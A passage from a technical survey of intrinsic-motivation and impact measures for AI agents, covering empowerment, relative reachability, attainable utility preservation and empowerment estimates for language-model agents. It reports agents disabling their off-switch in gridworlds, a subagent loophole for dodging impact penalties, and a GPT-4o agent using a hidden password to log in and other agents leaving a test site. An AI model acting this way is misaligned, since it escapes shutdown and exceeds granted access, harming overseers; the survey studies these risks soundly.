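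Setting β to zero makes the agent prefer the switch, but the score counts actions even if they do nothing. A panel of a hundred disconnected buttons would score 6.64 bits per step, compared with one bit for the working switch. Empowerment gives the panel zero bits.

An agent following the principle also tries to stay alive, because in these models a dead agent has only one action and one possible next state forever. In one simulation, agents could move among four rooms, each with a little food, and died if their energy ran out. The agent following the principle visited all four rooms and went straight to the food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time, and one that moved at random soon starved. In another simulation, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach its food. A mouse following the principle lured the cat around an obstacle,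 clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded only for surviving went clockwise up to 90% of the time.

Kiefer (2025) argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that this apparent will to live is already present in how the model divides the world into actions and states. On that view, the agent is less free of built-in goals than it seems, because the designer has decided which conditions leave it with no available actions.

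In an experiment similar to the die example, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did. Agents with a larger β spent more time there. Agents with a larger γ, which gives more weight to the distant future, spent less time there because they could not reliably reach food from the room and risked starving. The lack of control alone did not keep them away. In the die room nothing threatens the agent, and a larger γ raises the scores of both rooms in the same proportion, so looking further ahead would not change its choice.

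In another test, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly wandering pet. The fence was open about half the time when β was zero, and nearly all the time when β equalled α. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism. But the pet's movements raise the agent's score only because they are random, so the agent would also open the fence for a toy that moved at random.

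They also compared the principle with empowerment. In the four rooms, an agent maximising five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, a three-step empowerment agent held the pole upright, while the maximum occupancy agent swung it from side to side in what its designers call a dance. The short horizons may explain part of the difference, since the maximum occupancy agent takes its whole future into account. But a longer horizon would not by itself give an empowerment agent a reason to leave its best position, because empowerment rewards having options, while maximum occupancy rewards using them.

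The original experiments let the agent see its whole state. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the principle to agents that receive noisy observations and so must work with probabilities for the states they might be in.

### Predictive information

*Predictive information* is the mutual information between past and future observations:

I(past; future) = H(future) − H(future | past)

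Predictive information is high when the future is varied but can be predicted from the past. The die scores zero because earlier rolls don't help predict the next one, so this measure does not reward pure noise. But it can also be high for things the agent does not control. A clock hand that moves through twelve positions, starting from an unknown one, has a predictive information of 3.58 bits, because seeing it once is enough to predict every later position. An agent that cannot move the hand has zero empowerment over it.

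For the lamp, predictive information depends on how the person behaves. If they toss a coin every minute to set the switch, the lamp's past doesn't help predict its future, so predictive information is zero. It is also zero if they never touch the switch, because there is no uncertainty to remove. If they change the lamp's state in one minute out of ten, chosen at random, predictive information is 0.53 bits. If they change it every minute, an observer who did not know whether the lamp started on or off can predict it perfectly after one look, so predictive information is one bit. Empowerment is one bit in all four cases.

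Maximising predictive information thus favours regular but varied behaviour. When most of what an agent observes comes from its own movements, maximising predictive information may be close to exercising control. But in a world with many clocks, an agent could score just as well by watching them, without controlling anything.

### Relative reachability

All of these measures reward a more open future. *Impact measures* instead subtract a penalty for lost options from the reward for an ordinary task:

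total reward = task reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that would save a little time by walking through a vase. The penalty should outweigh that gain, but should not stop a robot from breaking eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

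The simplest way to measure deviation is to ask whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. But any irreversible change then receives the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed *relative reachability*, which compares how easily the agent can reach every state, not just the baseline:

d(s; b) = (1/N) Σ max[R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0], summed over all N states x

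Here s is the current state, b is the baseline, and R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from s. R equals 1 if the agent is already in x, falls as the number of steps to x increases, and is 0 if the agent cannot get there. In a version without discounting, R is the highest probability of ever reaching x. Because of the max, the agent is penalised for losses of reachability but not rewarded for gains.

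One test of relative reachability used a gridworld, a simulated world of square cells, where a box stood between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would be stuck. A slightly longer route pushed it to one side, where it could still move. An agent with no penalty took the shortest route. So did an agent with the simple penalty, which applied equally to both pushes because neither was exactly reversible. An agent with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route, because a box stuck in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

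Relative reachability does not fully solve the problem of the vases. Suppose there are a hundred vases, and the agent can break each one separately but cannot mend any. In the version without discounting, breaking the first vase makes half of all combinations of broken and unbroken vases unreachable, which gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75. After ten it is 0.999, so breaking the other ninety adds almost no further penalty.

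Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising a loss of empowerment instead, but rejected this because empowerment measures how many futures an agent can bring about, not which ones. If an agent destroys a dish of sushi and replaces it with a vase, it may have as many options as before, in which case the penalty would be zero. Relative reachability would count the loss of every state that contained the sushi.

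This measure can count outcomes as options even when they happen by chance. Suppose a robot could open the glass case and jam the die for good. While the die keeps rolling, every face will eventually come up, so without discounting all six count as reachable, even if the robot can't choose between them. If reachability is averaged over only the six faces, jamming the die lowers the average by 5/6. Cutting the wire to the lamp removes one of the lamp's two states, which lowers the average over those two states by 1/2.

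### Which baseline?

The choice of baseline caused as many problems as the measure of deviation. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer, and an agent with a relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

An *inaction baseline*, which compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, removes this incentive but creates another, for the agent to undo its own work. In a second gridworld, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase fell and broke. With this baseline and discounted reachability, the agent saved the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so each further step with an intact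 vase counted as a deviation from the baseline.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which Krakovna and colleagues later adopted in modified form. At each step, it compares the agent's action with doing nothing from that point on. The agent is then penalised only once for saving the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. Because some actions have delayed effects, such as placing a vase on a belt that will later drop it, the calculation also has to follow both alternatives several steps into the future.

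### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced the reachability of states with the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives an action a in state s the penalty

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Each i is an auxiliary goal expressed as a reward function, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to earn under goal i, with later reward discounted, if it took action a in state s and then did its best. Before multiplying by λ, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total value of doing nothing, so that the scale of the auxiliary rewards does not matter.

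The auxiliary goals need not resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, usually 30 at a time, and found that five were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner in one gridworld. They argue that this works because the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. A robot that breaks factory equipment becomes worse at many tasks, probably including the one its designer should have specified.

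Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Staying on makes an agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage it from disabling its off-switch. In one gridworld, an agent would be shut down before reaching its goal unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps. Agents with relative reachability, or with a version of attainable utility preservation that counted only losses, disabled the switch. The agent with the full penalty left it alone and was shut down.

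The full version also gave the best outcome in the other four gridworlds, where the agent had to avoid trapping the crate, bumping into a person, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. This version had a perfect model of each world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error, and compared actions only one step ahead, failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains, so the results support those two choices more than they support the use of auxiliary goals. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

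### Problems that later work found

Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside very small worlds. By contrast, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied attainable utility preservation to large random environments in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. These environments were based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules. With only one random auxiliary goal, their agent completed its task and avoided many side effects.

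Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of impact measures, discusses a self-driving car on a bend, which will crash if it does nothing. A car that compares its actions with this baseline may treat serious damage as normal. Krakovna and colleagues had already noted that such a car would incur no penalty for spilling coffee over its passengers, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway.

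A more serious problem is that both measures consider only the agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel describe a loophole, which Stuart Armstrong had analysed, in which an agent builds a second agent to act for it. If the first agent cannot control the second, the second agent's abilities do not count as the first's, so the first can bring about a large increase in power without incurring the penalty for gains. The loophole does not let an agent escape a penalty for losses in the same way. However, neither formula refers to what other people can still do, and a sufficiently powerful agent could cause a great deal of damage while remaining able to reach nearly all the states it could reach before.

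Some impact measures avoid this by comparing features of the world instead of abilities. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal to track billions of such features, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. An agent can't escape this kind of penalty by creating a second agent, but someone must decide which features matter. If the measure were only the amount of matter displaced, a tiny change in the Earth's orbit would register as a larger impact than the death of everyone on Earth.

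Every impact penalty also needs a value for λ. If it is too low, the agent ignores the penalty, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. One could start with a high value and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Naiff and Goel warn that this works only if there is a range of values that are both safe and useful, and if people can tell when the agent has left it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts while the agent runs, which gives formal guarantees on how often the agent violates a limit. The method also allows other scores in place of the Q-values. The designer must still choose a score that reflects the harms that matter, because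 the guarantees can only be as good as the score.

The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | What it counts | Does chance count? | Does it need a baseline? | More, or only no less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Futures the agent can select through its actions | No; noise usually lowers it | No | More |
| Causal path entropy | Variety of paths from the present state | Yes | No | More |
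| Maximum occupancy | Variety of actions and of their results | Yes, if β is above zero | No | More |
| Predictive information | Variety in future observations that past ones predict | Not pure noise, but uncontrolled regularities count | No | More |
| Relative reachability | Loss of access to states | Yes, if chance can bring a state about | Yes | No less |
| Attainable utility preservation | Change in the agent's ability to pursue a set of goals | Yes, through expected rewards | Yes | Neither less nor more |

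## Can empowerment be computed outside toy worlds?

The empowerment values given so far came from counting cells on a floor or from a formula for a single switch. Most agents have too many possible action sequences to list, and nobody knows the exact probabilities of their results. Exact calculation therefore works only in small worlds, and researchers use approximations everywhere else.

### The exact method

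The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972, finds the capacity of any channel with a finite number of actions and results. It has five steps:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Work out how often each result would then occur overall, p(s′).
3. Score each action by how much its own results differ from that overall mix: D(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)], summed over the results s′.
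4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the values stop changing.

The average score, weighted by the probabilities of the actions, is the mutual information for that round.

Take the switch whose "down" position always turns the lamp off and whose "up" position turns it on half the time. If the person uses both positions equally often, the lamp is on a quarter of the time. "Down" then scores 0.415 bits and "up" scores 0.208 bits. Step 4 turns the two probabilities of 0.5 into 0.667 for "down" and 0.577 for "up", and rescaling gives "up" a new probability of 0.464. The next rounds go as follows:

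| Round | Probability of "up" | Score of "down" | Score of "up" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

In every round, the capacity lies between the mutual information and the highest score, so a program can stop when those two bounds are close enough.

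### The number of sequences

For horizons longer than one step, the algorithm treats each sequence of actions as a single action. A robot with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and 9,765,625 of ten. On the open floor it can reach 221 cells in ten steps. If its moves sometimes fail at random, the algorithm may need the probability of ending in each cell after each sequence, which is more than two billion numbers for one starting position.

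In a deterministic world, a program can keep a list of the cells the robot could have reached so far and extend it one step at a time, without looking at individual sequences. This shortcut doesn't work when moves can fail, because the capacity then depends on how much the results of different sequences overlap.

The exact method is still practical for small problems. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) calculates three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi with 500 possible states and six actions, which gives 216 action sequences per state.

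Leaving out the maximisation and giving every action sequence the same probability saves computation, but it can underestimate empowerment. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with a hundred actions, of which ninety-nine lead to one state and the last leads to another. The agent can choose between two states, so its empowerment is one bit. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits because the agent almost never picks the last action. Longer horizons can make the error worse. In another of their examples, the agent can fall into a state it cannot escape. From one starting state, empowerment was one bit at every horizon from one to five steps, but the value with equal probabilities fell from 1 bit to 0.19 bits because more and more of the sequences ended in the trap.

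A better way to save work is to discard most of the sequences. Salge and colleagues describe a method called *impoverished empowerment*, in which a program examines all the short sequences, keeps the few that contribute most to empowerment, and extends only those. If the robot kept ten of its five-step sequences and tried every five-step continuation, it would examine 31,250 ten-step sequences instead of nearly ten million. However, the program would miss a useful tool if the only route to it started with a sequence discarded after five steps.

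### Continuous worlds

Positions and speeds in the physical world vary continuously, which can make empowerment infinite. An agent that could set a dial to any real number and read it back perfectly could send an unlimited amount of information. Only noise or limited precision makes empowerment finite, so the designer has to decide how much noise to assume.

The simplest approach is to sort the continuous values into bins and use the exact method, but the bin boundaries can create false options. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent moving along a line in steps of 0.2, with positions rounded to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 it can reach positions that round to 1 and to 2. At 1.0 everything it can reach rounds to 1, so it appears to have no influence, although the line is the same everywhere.

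Jung and colleagues avoided bins by drawing random samples (Monte Carlo integration). For each action sequence, their program draws possible results from a model of the world. It then calculates how likely each result would have been under every other sequence. A result that only one sequence could plausibly have produced raises that sequence's score. The program then runs the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with these estimated scores instead of exact ones.

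This works with any model that can supply samples and their probabilities. Jung and colleagues assumed that the noise followed a normal distribution. Because the program compares every sequence with every other, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of sequences. For the robot with five actions, five-step sequences need about ten million comparisons per sample, and ten-step sequences need about 95 trillion. Salge and colleagues noted in 2013 that all published applications were too slow to run while a robot was moving.

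Jung and colleagues also let the agent learn its model from experience. The model predicted the result of one action, and the program then started the next prediction from the most likely result, usually for three or five steps. This ignores the uncertainty in the earlier predictions, so it understates the noise and tends to overestimate empowerment. They considered the error negligible at such short horizons.

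### The linear-Gaussian approximation

A much faster method assumes that small actions have proportional effects, so that pushing twice as hard moves the robot twice as far. It also assumes normally distributed noise and limits the average power of the actions. The agent's influence then splits into separate directions, each of which works as an independent channel:

C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ)

Here gᵢ is how strongly actions affect direction i compared with the noise, and Pᵢ is the power the agent puts into that direction. The maximum is over all ways of dividing a total power P among the directions.

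The rule for dividing the power is called *water-filling*. The agent puts all its power into the strongest direction until adding more there would help no more than adding it to the next strongest, and then it puts power into both. Suppose a robot can influence its forward motion with a strength of 4 and its sideways motion with a strength of 1. With a total power of 0.75, it should put everything into forward motion, which gives one bit. With a total power of 2.75, it should put 1.75 into forward motion and 1 into sideways motion, which gives two bits.

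The power limit can change which state is best. Suppose that in another position the robot could influence only its forward motion, but with a strength of 5. This position has more empowerment at the lower power (1.12 bits against 1) but less at the higher power (1.94 bits against 2). Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in a simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, empowerment was highest when the pendulum was upright, but with a stronger motor a second peak appeared where the pendulum hung straight down, and the controller could leave it hanging there.

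The assumption of proportional effects also smooths over sudden changes, such as when a robot gets close enough to push a box. These changes are among the things empowerment is best at detecting in small worlds. And real motors have a maximum force rather than a limit on average power.

In exchange, the method is fast enough for large groups. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* applies it to a simulated flock of 125 agents. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise and divides its own power accordingly. The program repeats this step until no agent can gain by changing its division. The computation needed for each round grows with the square of the number of agents.

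### Learning a lower bound

All of these methods need the probability of each result, which the agent may not know. Barber and Agakov (2003) provided a way around this in *Information Maximization in Noisy Channels*. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so instead of asking how well the actions predict the result, one can ask how well the result reveals the actions. Their bound for an agent that starts in state s is

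I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(A | s, S′)]

H(A | s) is the uncertainty about the agent's choice of actions, and E is the average over what actually happens. The *decoder* q is any rule that, given the starting state and the result, assigns a probability to each action sequence that might have connected them. The right-hand side equals the mutual information if the decoder's probabilities are correct, and is lower otherwise.

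For example, the switch that works nine times in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits. For someone who sees the lamp and is 90% confident about the position of the switch, the formula gives exactly this value. For someone who is 98% confident, it gives only 0.41 bits, because confident mistakes lower the value sharply, and for someone who always says "fifty-fifty", it gives zero.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015) alternated between training two neural networks to estimate empowerment in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. One network learned to choose action sequences, and the other learned to infer from images which sequence the agent had used. The agent never had to calculate the probability of a result, because it could try its actions and see what happened. In problems small enough to compute empowerment exactly, this method produced the same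 behaviour as the exact one.

The gap between a lower bound and the true value is unknown. A low score may mean that the agent has few options, or that it has many but the decoder has not yet learned to recognise them. An agent comparing states may therefore prefer a familiar state to a better one that its decoder handles badly.

*Contrastive* estimators don't need to reconstruct the actions. A model receives the agent's actions and K possible futures, one that followed those actions and the rest from other runs. It learns to pick out the real one, which is easier when the actions have more influence on the future. This works well with images and text, where predicting every detail would be very hard. However, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ K bits, so 128 candidates give at most 7 bits, however much influence the agent has.

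Researchers can also simplify the observations first. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) describes a method that learns a compact description of camera images and estimates empowerment from it.

### Why learning skills is not enough

These estimators have been most successful in *skill discovery*, where an agent learns a varied set of behaviours without an external reward. At the start of each run, the program picks a skill at random. It then rewards the agent for reaching states from which a decoder can identify the skill. After enough training, one skill might take a simulated robot to the north wall and another to the south wall.

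This training raises effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the most that any set of skills could achieve, so it might seem that better skill discovery would eventually deliver both.

Training normally begins from the same state each time, which makes it hard to compare empowerment across states. The robot in the corner of the large room can reach 21 cells in five steps. Skill discovery could teach it to reach each of them reliably, giving it the full 4.39 bits available from the corner, but it wouldn't learn that it could have 5.93 bits on the open floor. To find that out, it would have to learn a good set of skills from each of many starting states, compare the results, and then learn another policy for moving to the best state. The comparisons would also depend on how well training had gone at each state.

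The two goals also call for different behaviour, as in the example of the hiker. Ji and colleagues say they know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in continuous worlds with many dimensions. Mohamed and Rezende's method comes closest because it searches for the best choice of action sequences at each state, but it fixes each sequence in advance and gives only a lower bound.

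### The limit on learning from samples

Faster computers cannot remove every obstacle. McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that no method can guarantee a large value from a realistic number of samples without assumptions about where the samples come from. Suppose a method produces an estimate that, for any source of data, is no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. Given N samples, with N at least 50, there is then at least a 96% chance that its estimate is no higher than

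2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits

A nat is the unit of information that comes from using natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.

The reason is similar to the birthday problem. Suppose someone presses a thousand random combinations of switches and sees a different pattern of lamps each time. This is strong evidence that many patterns are possible, since a small number would have produced repeats. But a million possible patterns and a trillion would both be likely to give few or no repeats, so a thousand samples are too few to distinguish them reliably. In general, N samples can rule out numbers of patterns well below N², but cannot show that the number is much larger than N².

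A million samples can therefore guarantee at most about 47 bits. A wall with a hundred working switches, each with its own lamp, has a capacity of 100 bits, and guaranteeing that much would take over 90 trillion samples. With a thousand switches, the number of samples needed would have about 150 digits. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) describes the same problem, that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information.

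An electrician with a wiring diagram could work out the capacity of the wall immediately. Someone who merely assumed that each switch affects only its own lamp could test the switches one at a time and add up the results. The theorem rules out guarantees that hold for every possible source of data, so it does not apply to people who know something about how the world works, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the samples.

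Estimates without a guarantee can do better. McAllester and Stratos propose training one model to predict the result and another to predict it from the actions, then subtracting the remaining uncertainty of the second from that of the first. They compared this with existing estimators on artificial data for which they knew the true answer. At each of 3,000 training steps, every estimator received 128 samples. The results, converted to bits, include:

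| True value | Contrastive estimator | MINE, a neural-network lower bound | Difference of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 49.9 | 150.3 |

The researchers tuned each estimator's settings using the true answer, so these results are best cases. The new method was far more accurate, but its estimate can be too high as well as too low, because each model can be wrong by a different amount. In a test on unrelated pairs of sentences, it estimated the mutual information at about −2.6 bits, although mutual information is never negative.

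This limit matters most in worlds with many controllable details. An estimator whose estimates cannot exceed 7 bits gives the same score to a room with ten switches and a room with a thousand, so an agent using it would have no reason to prefer either. A designer can keep the estimates small by counting only a few features, but must then decide which ones.

### Mobile robots

Empowerment is easier to compute for robots because engineers often know the equations that govern their motion. In *C-STEP*, Daubt and Redder (2026) use these equations to estimate how much room a robot has to manoeuvre. They define empowerment as the logarithm of the volume of space the robot can reach within a fixed time without a collision, instead of as channel capacity, which would be infinite for a robot that moves without noise.

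The program samples possible control signals and simulates where each would take the robot. It draws a boundary around the end points, subtracts the regions where the simulated robot would have crashed, and takes the logarithm of the remaining volume. A drone flying fast towards a wall has less space available than one hovering in the same place, because many of its possible paths end in a crash.

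Daubt and Redder then multiply an ordinary reward for approaching a target by log(c × volume), where the designer chooses c. The reward becomes negative if the volume falls below 1/c, so a smaller c makes the robot more cautious. They suggest setting the horizon to the time the robot needs to stop from its maximum speed. With a much longer horizon, nearly every path might end in a collision.

In a simulated maze, a ball trained with the ordinary reward took a short, narrow path, while one trained with the new reward took a longer, wider one. A simulated drone tested on 100 maps reached its target on 82% of them with the ordinary reward and 99% with c set to 0.5, though its average time to clear the obstacle rose from 6.6 to 7.6 seconds. With c set to 1, the drone succeeded on 92% of the maps and spent 72% less time within ten centimetres of an obstacle.

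These results show that an approximate form of empowerment can be useful when combined with a task. The only comparison was with a robot that had no separate reward for safety, so the results do not show that empowerment is better than other ways of making robots safe. The measure is also narrower than the original because it counts only where the robot can go, so the ability to pick up a tool would add nothing. Its value also depends on the unit of distance.

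### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a model such as GPT-4o reads text, chooses an action, and reads the result. Nobody can write down equations for what such an agent might do on a website, so in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate effective empowerment from records of the agent's behaviour. They wanted to know whether effective empowerment could measure an agent's general ability without a set of test questions.

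The measure is the mutual information between the agent's next action and a later state, given the present state, averaged over the states the agent visits. A language model first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. A contrastive estimator then learns to score how well a possible future matches the present situation and action together, and how well it matches the situation alone. The average difference between the two scores is the estimated influence of the action.

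Song and colleagues checked this against exact calculations in two text-based games: a small grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between three rods. The estimated and exact values for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means that both put the states in the same order. When the researchers reworded the descriptions at random, the average error in the grid was 0.05 bits for the new method and 0.30 bits when each text was counted as a separate state.

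In both games, agents with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward. When Song and colleagues stopped asking the model to reason before acting, its empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The games were small enough for the researchers to calculate the maximum possible empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The agents achieved a smaller share of that maximum in games with more boxes or discs.

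They then tested four models on WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of several kinds of website. The correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 on a code-hosting site, a discussion forum, and the administration pages of an online shop. The shop itself showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page. Across all sites combined, the correlation was only 0.39. Even the high correlations are limited evidence, because they come from just four models, all from 2024 or 2025.

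Some of the failures show that effective empowerment can be high even when an agent fails its tasks. On the forum tasks, one model left the test site in 40% of its runs and browsed the real internet. It reached many different pages, which raised its estimated empowerment, but it did not complete its tasks. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service requests, larger models had higher empowerment on airline tasks. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented many invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. Those messages counted as influence over the future in the same way as a completed order would have.

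The most promising result for safety came from a version of the shop's administration pages that required a login. GPT-4o found the username and password on a hidden page and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. (True empowerment cannot be negative, but the estimate can be, because it is calculated by subtracting one score from another.) This suggests that a monitor could detect when an agent gains access to something important without a list of every action to watch for.

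Such a monitor would still miss power that the agent does not use. An agent that has an administrator's password but does the same routine task every day would have low effective empowerment, even if it could delete the whole site. Detecting this unused power requires calculating potential empowerment, which Song and colleagues did only in the games.

### What needs a better model of the world

Researchers can compute exact potential empowerment if they know the probabilities of each action's outcomes and the number of action sequences is small. They can estimate a robot's potential empowerment over a few seconds from its equations of motion. If they can run an agent hundreds of times, they can estimate how much its actual behaviour influences what happens next.

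None of this lets us compute the empowerment of a person over the next year, or of a civilisation over the next century. That would require a model of the consequences of every possible course of action, including those nobody has ever taken.

A model trained on records of what people usually do would not solve the problem, because it is least reliable for unusual actions, and the maximisation searches through those too. If the model wrongly predicts that an unusual action would open up many possibilities, the calculation will count them as real. A more cautious model can instead underestimate empowerment. Salge and colleagues point out that if a model represents ignorance as noise, it cannot distinguish an unfamiliar situation from one where the results of actions are truly random. Empowerment in the unfamiliar situation then appears low because nobody has learned what one could do there.

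## Does keeping options open prepare an agent for goals it does not yet know?

Empowerment would be a good general-purpose goal if states with many options were good starting points for whatever the agent later had to do. Salge and colleagues call this the AI Empowerment Hypothesis. They propose that an agent that maximises empowerment, with no task in mind, will behave in ways that are "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour". They do not say how wide that range is. They ask when maximising empowerment would help with a task specified later, but offer examples, such as the maze and the balanced pole, instead of a general answer.

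Ji and colleagues give what they call a partial answer in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (October 2026). They prove that empowerment guarantees a certain average reward if nothing distinguishes one state from another in advance. They also describe three ways in which the guarantee can mislead or fail.

### Empowerment as a radius

Ji and colleagues define a skill's *future* as the probabilities of the agent being in each state at a randomly chosen later moment if it follows that skill from its present state. A discount factor γ sets how far ahead that moment tends to be. The average is 19 steps when γ is 0.95 and one step when γ is 0.5.

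They compare futures using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s) / q(s)]

If q is a forecast and p gives the true probabilities, the divergence is the average penalty, in bits, for relying on the forecast. It is zero when the two match, and it grows quickly when the forecast gives a low probability to something that often happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a lamp a 90% chance of being on. The divergence is 0.15 bits if the person in the room then turns it on, and 3.32 bits if they turn it off.

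Now suppose the person hears the forecast first and sets the switch to make it look as bad as possible. The forecaster's safest choice is fifty-fifty, which costs one bit either way. One bit is also the empowerment that a working switch provides, and the same equality holds in general:

E(s) = min over q of [max over p of D(p ‖ q)]

Here p ranges over every future the agent could produce from state s. The safest forecast is the centre of this set, and its worst penalty is the set's radius. A state therefore has high empowerment when no single forecast comes close to all the futures the agent could produce from it.

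To achieve its full empowerment, an agent must choose among skills at the edge of the set that are all equally far from the centre. For example, with the switch whose "up" position works only half the time, the safest forecast gives the lamp a 20% chance of being on. Each position of the switch is 0.322 bits from that forecast, and this distance equals the capacity.

The equality between capacity and radius is a standard result in information theory. Ji and colleagues use it to make precise Klyubin and colleagues' earlier observation, from their maze, that empowered states are "central". But centrality in the maze meant a short average distance to the other cells, while here it refers to how hard the agent's future is to forecast. The theorem does not show that the two always coincide.

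### Doors and keys

In an open grid of five by five cells, empowerment was highest in the middle, but walls can move the peak to a doorway. Suppose a wall one cell thick, with a doorway at one end, separates two rooms of that size. In two steps, a robot can reach 13 cells from the middle of a room but only 7 from the doorway. In five steps, it can reach 26 from the middle and 31 from the doorway, so the doorway has higher empowerment (4.95 bits against 4.70).

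Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in eight-by-eight grids divided by a wall. When the opening was in the middle of the wall, it had high empowerment at both short and long horizons. When it was in a corner, empowerment was higher in the middle of each room at the short horizon and higher at the opening at the long horizon.

They explain this by expressing empowerment as effort saved. An agent repeatedly starts from the same state, follows a skill, and stops at a random moment. If it wants the lamp on, it needs two attempts on average when it sets the switch at random, but only one when it picks the right position. The saving is log₂ 2 − log₂ 1, or one bit. Empowerment is the average saving with the best possible set of skills. In a doorway, choosing between "go left" and "go right" saves many attempts because the two skills lead to different rooms. The formula holds for every state,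 though, so it shows why doorways can score high but doesn't prove that they always do. In the two-room example, the doorway scores low at a horizon of two steps.

Another of their experiments resembles Salge and colleagues' question about owning a corkscrew. An agent started at the bottom of a corridor in a five-by-five grid. A key lay at the top of the corridor, and the agent could not enter parts of the grid without it. The agent received no reward for getting the key or entering those areas. An agent trained to seek high empowerment walked up the corridor, picked up the key, and went back to the middle of the grid. The most empowered state was the central cell with the key, so the result depended on what the agent could do as well as where it was. The researchers calculated empowerment from exact knowledge of the grid, including what the key opened, and an agent without that knowledge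 would have had no reason to seek the key.

### A guarantee for evenly spread goals

The main positive theorem concerns an agent that already has a set of skills when it learns its goal. It picks the skill that will earn the most reward on average. The theorem states that

average return from the best skill ≥ 0.34 × I(Z; S₊)

where I(Z; S₊) is the mutual information, in bits, between the choice of skill and the future state. The average on the left is taken over all the goals the agent might receive. Without knowing its goal, the agent would earn zero on average, so the whole return comes from being able to choose.

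The theorem assumes that:

- the world has a finite number of states;
- reward depends only on the state the agent is in at the random later moment, and not on its route or actions;
- each state's reward is an independent draw from the same normal distribution with a mean of zero, so every state is as likely to be bad as good;
- the agent knows all the rewards before it chooses a skill, and needs no further training to use it.

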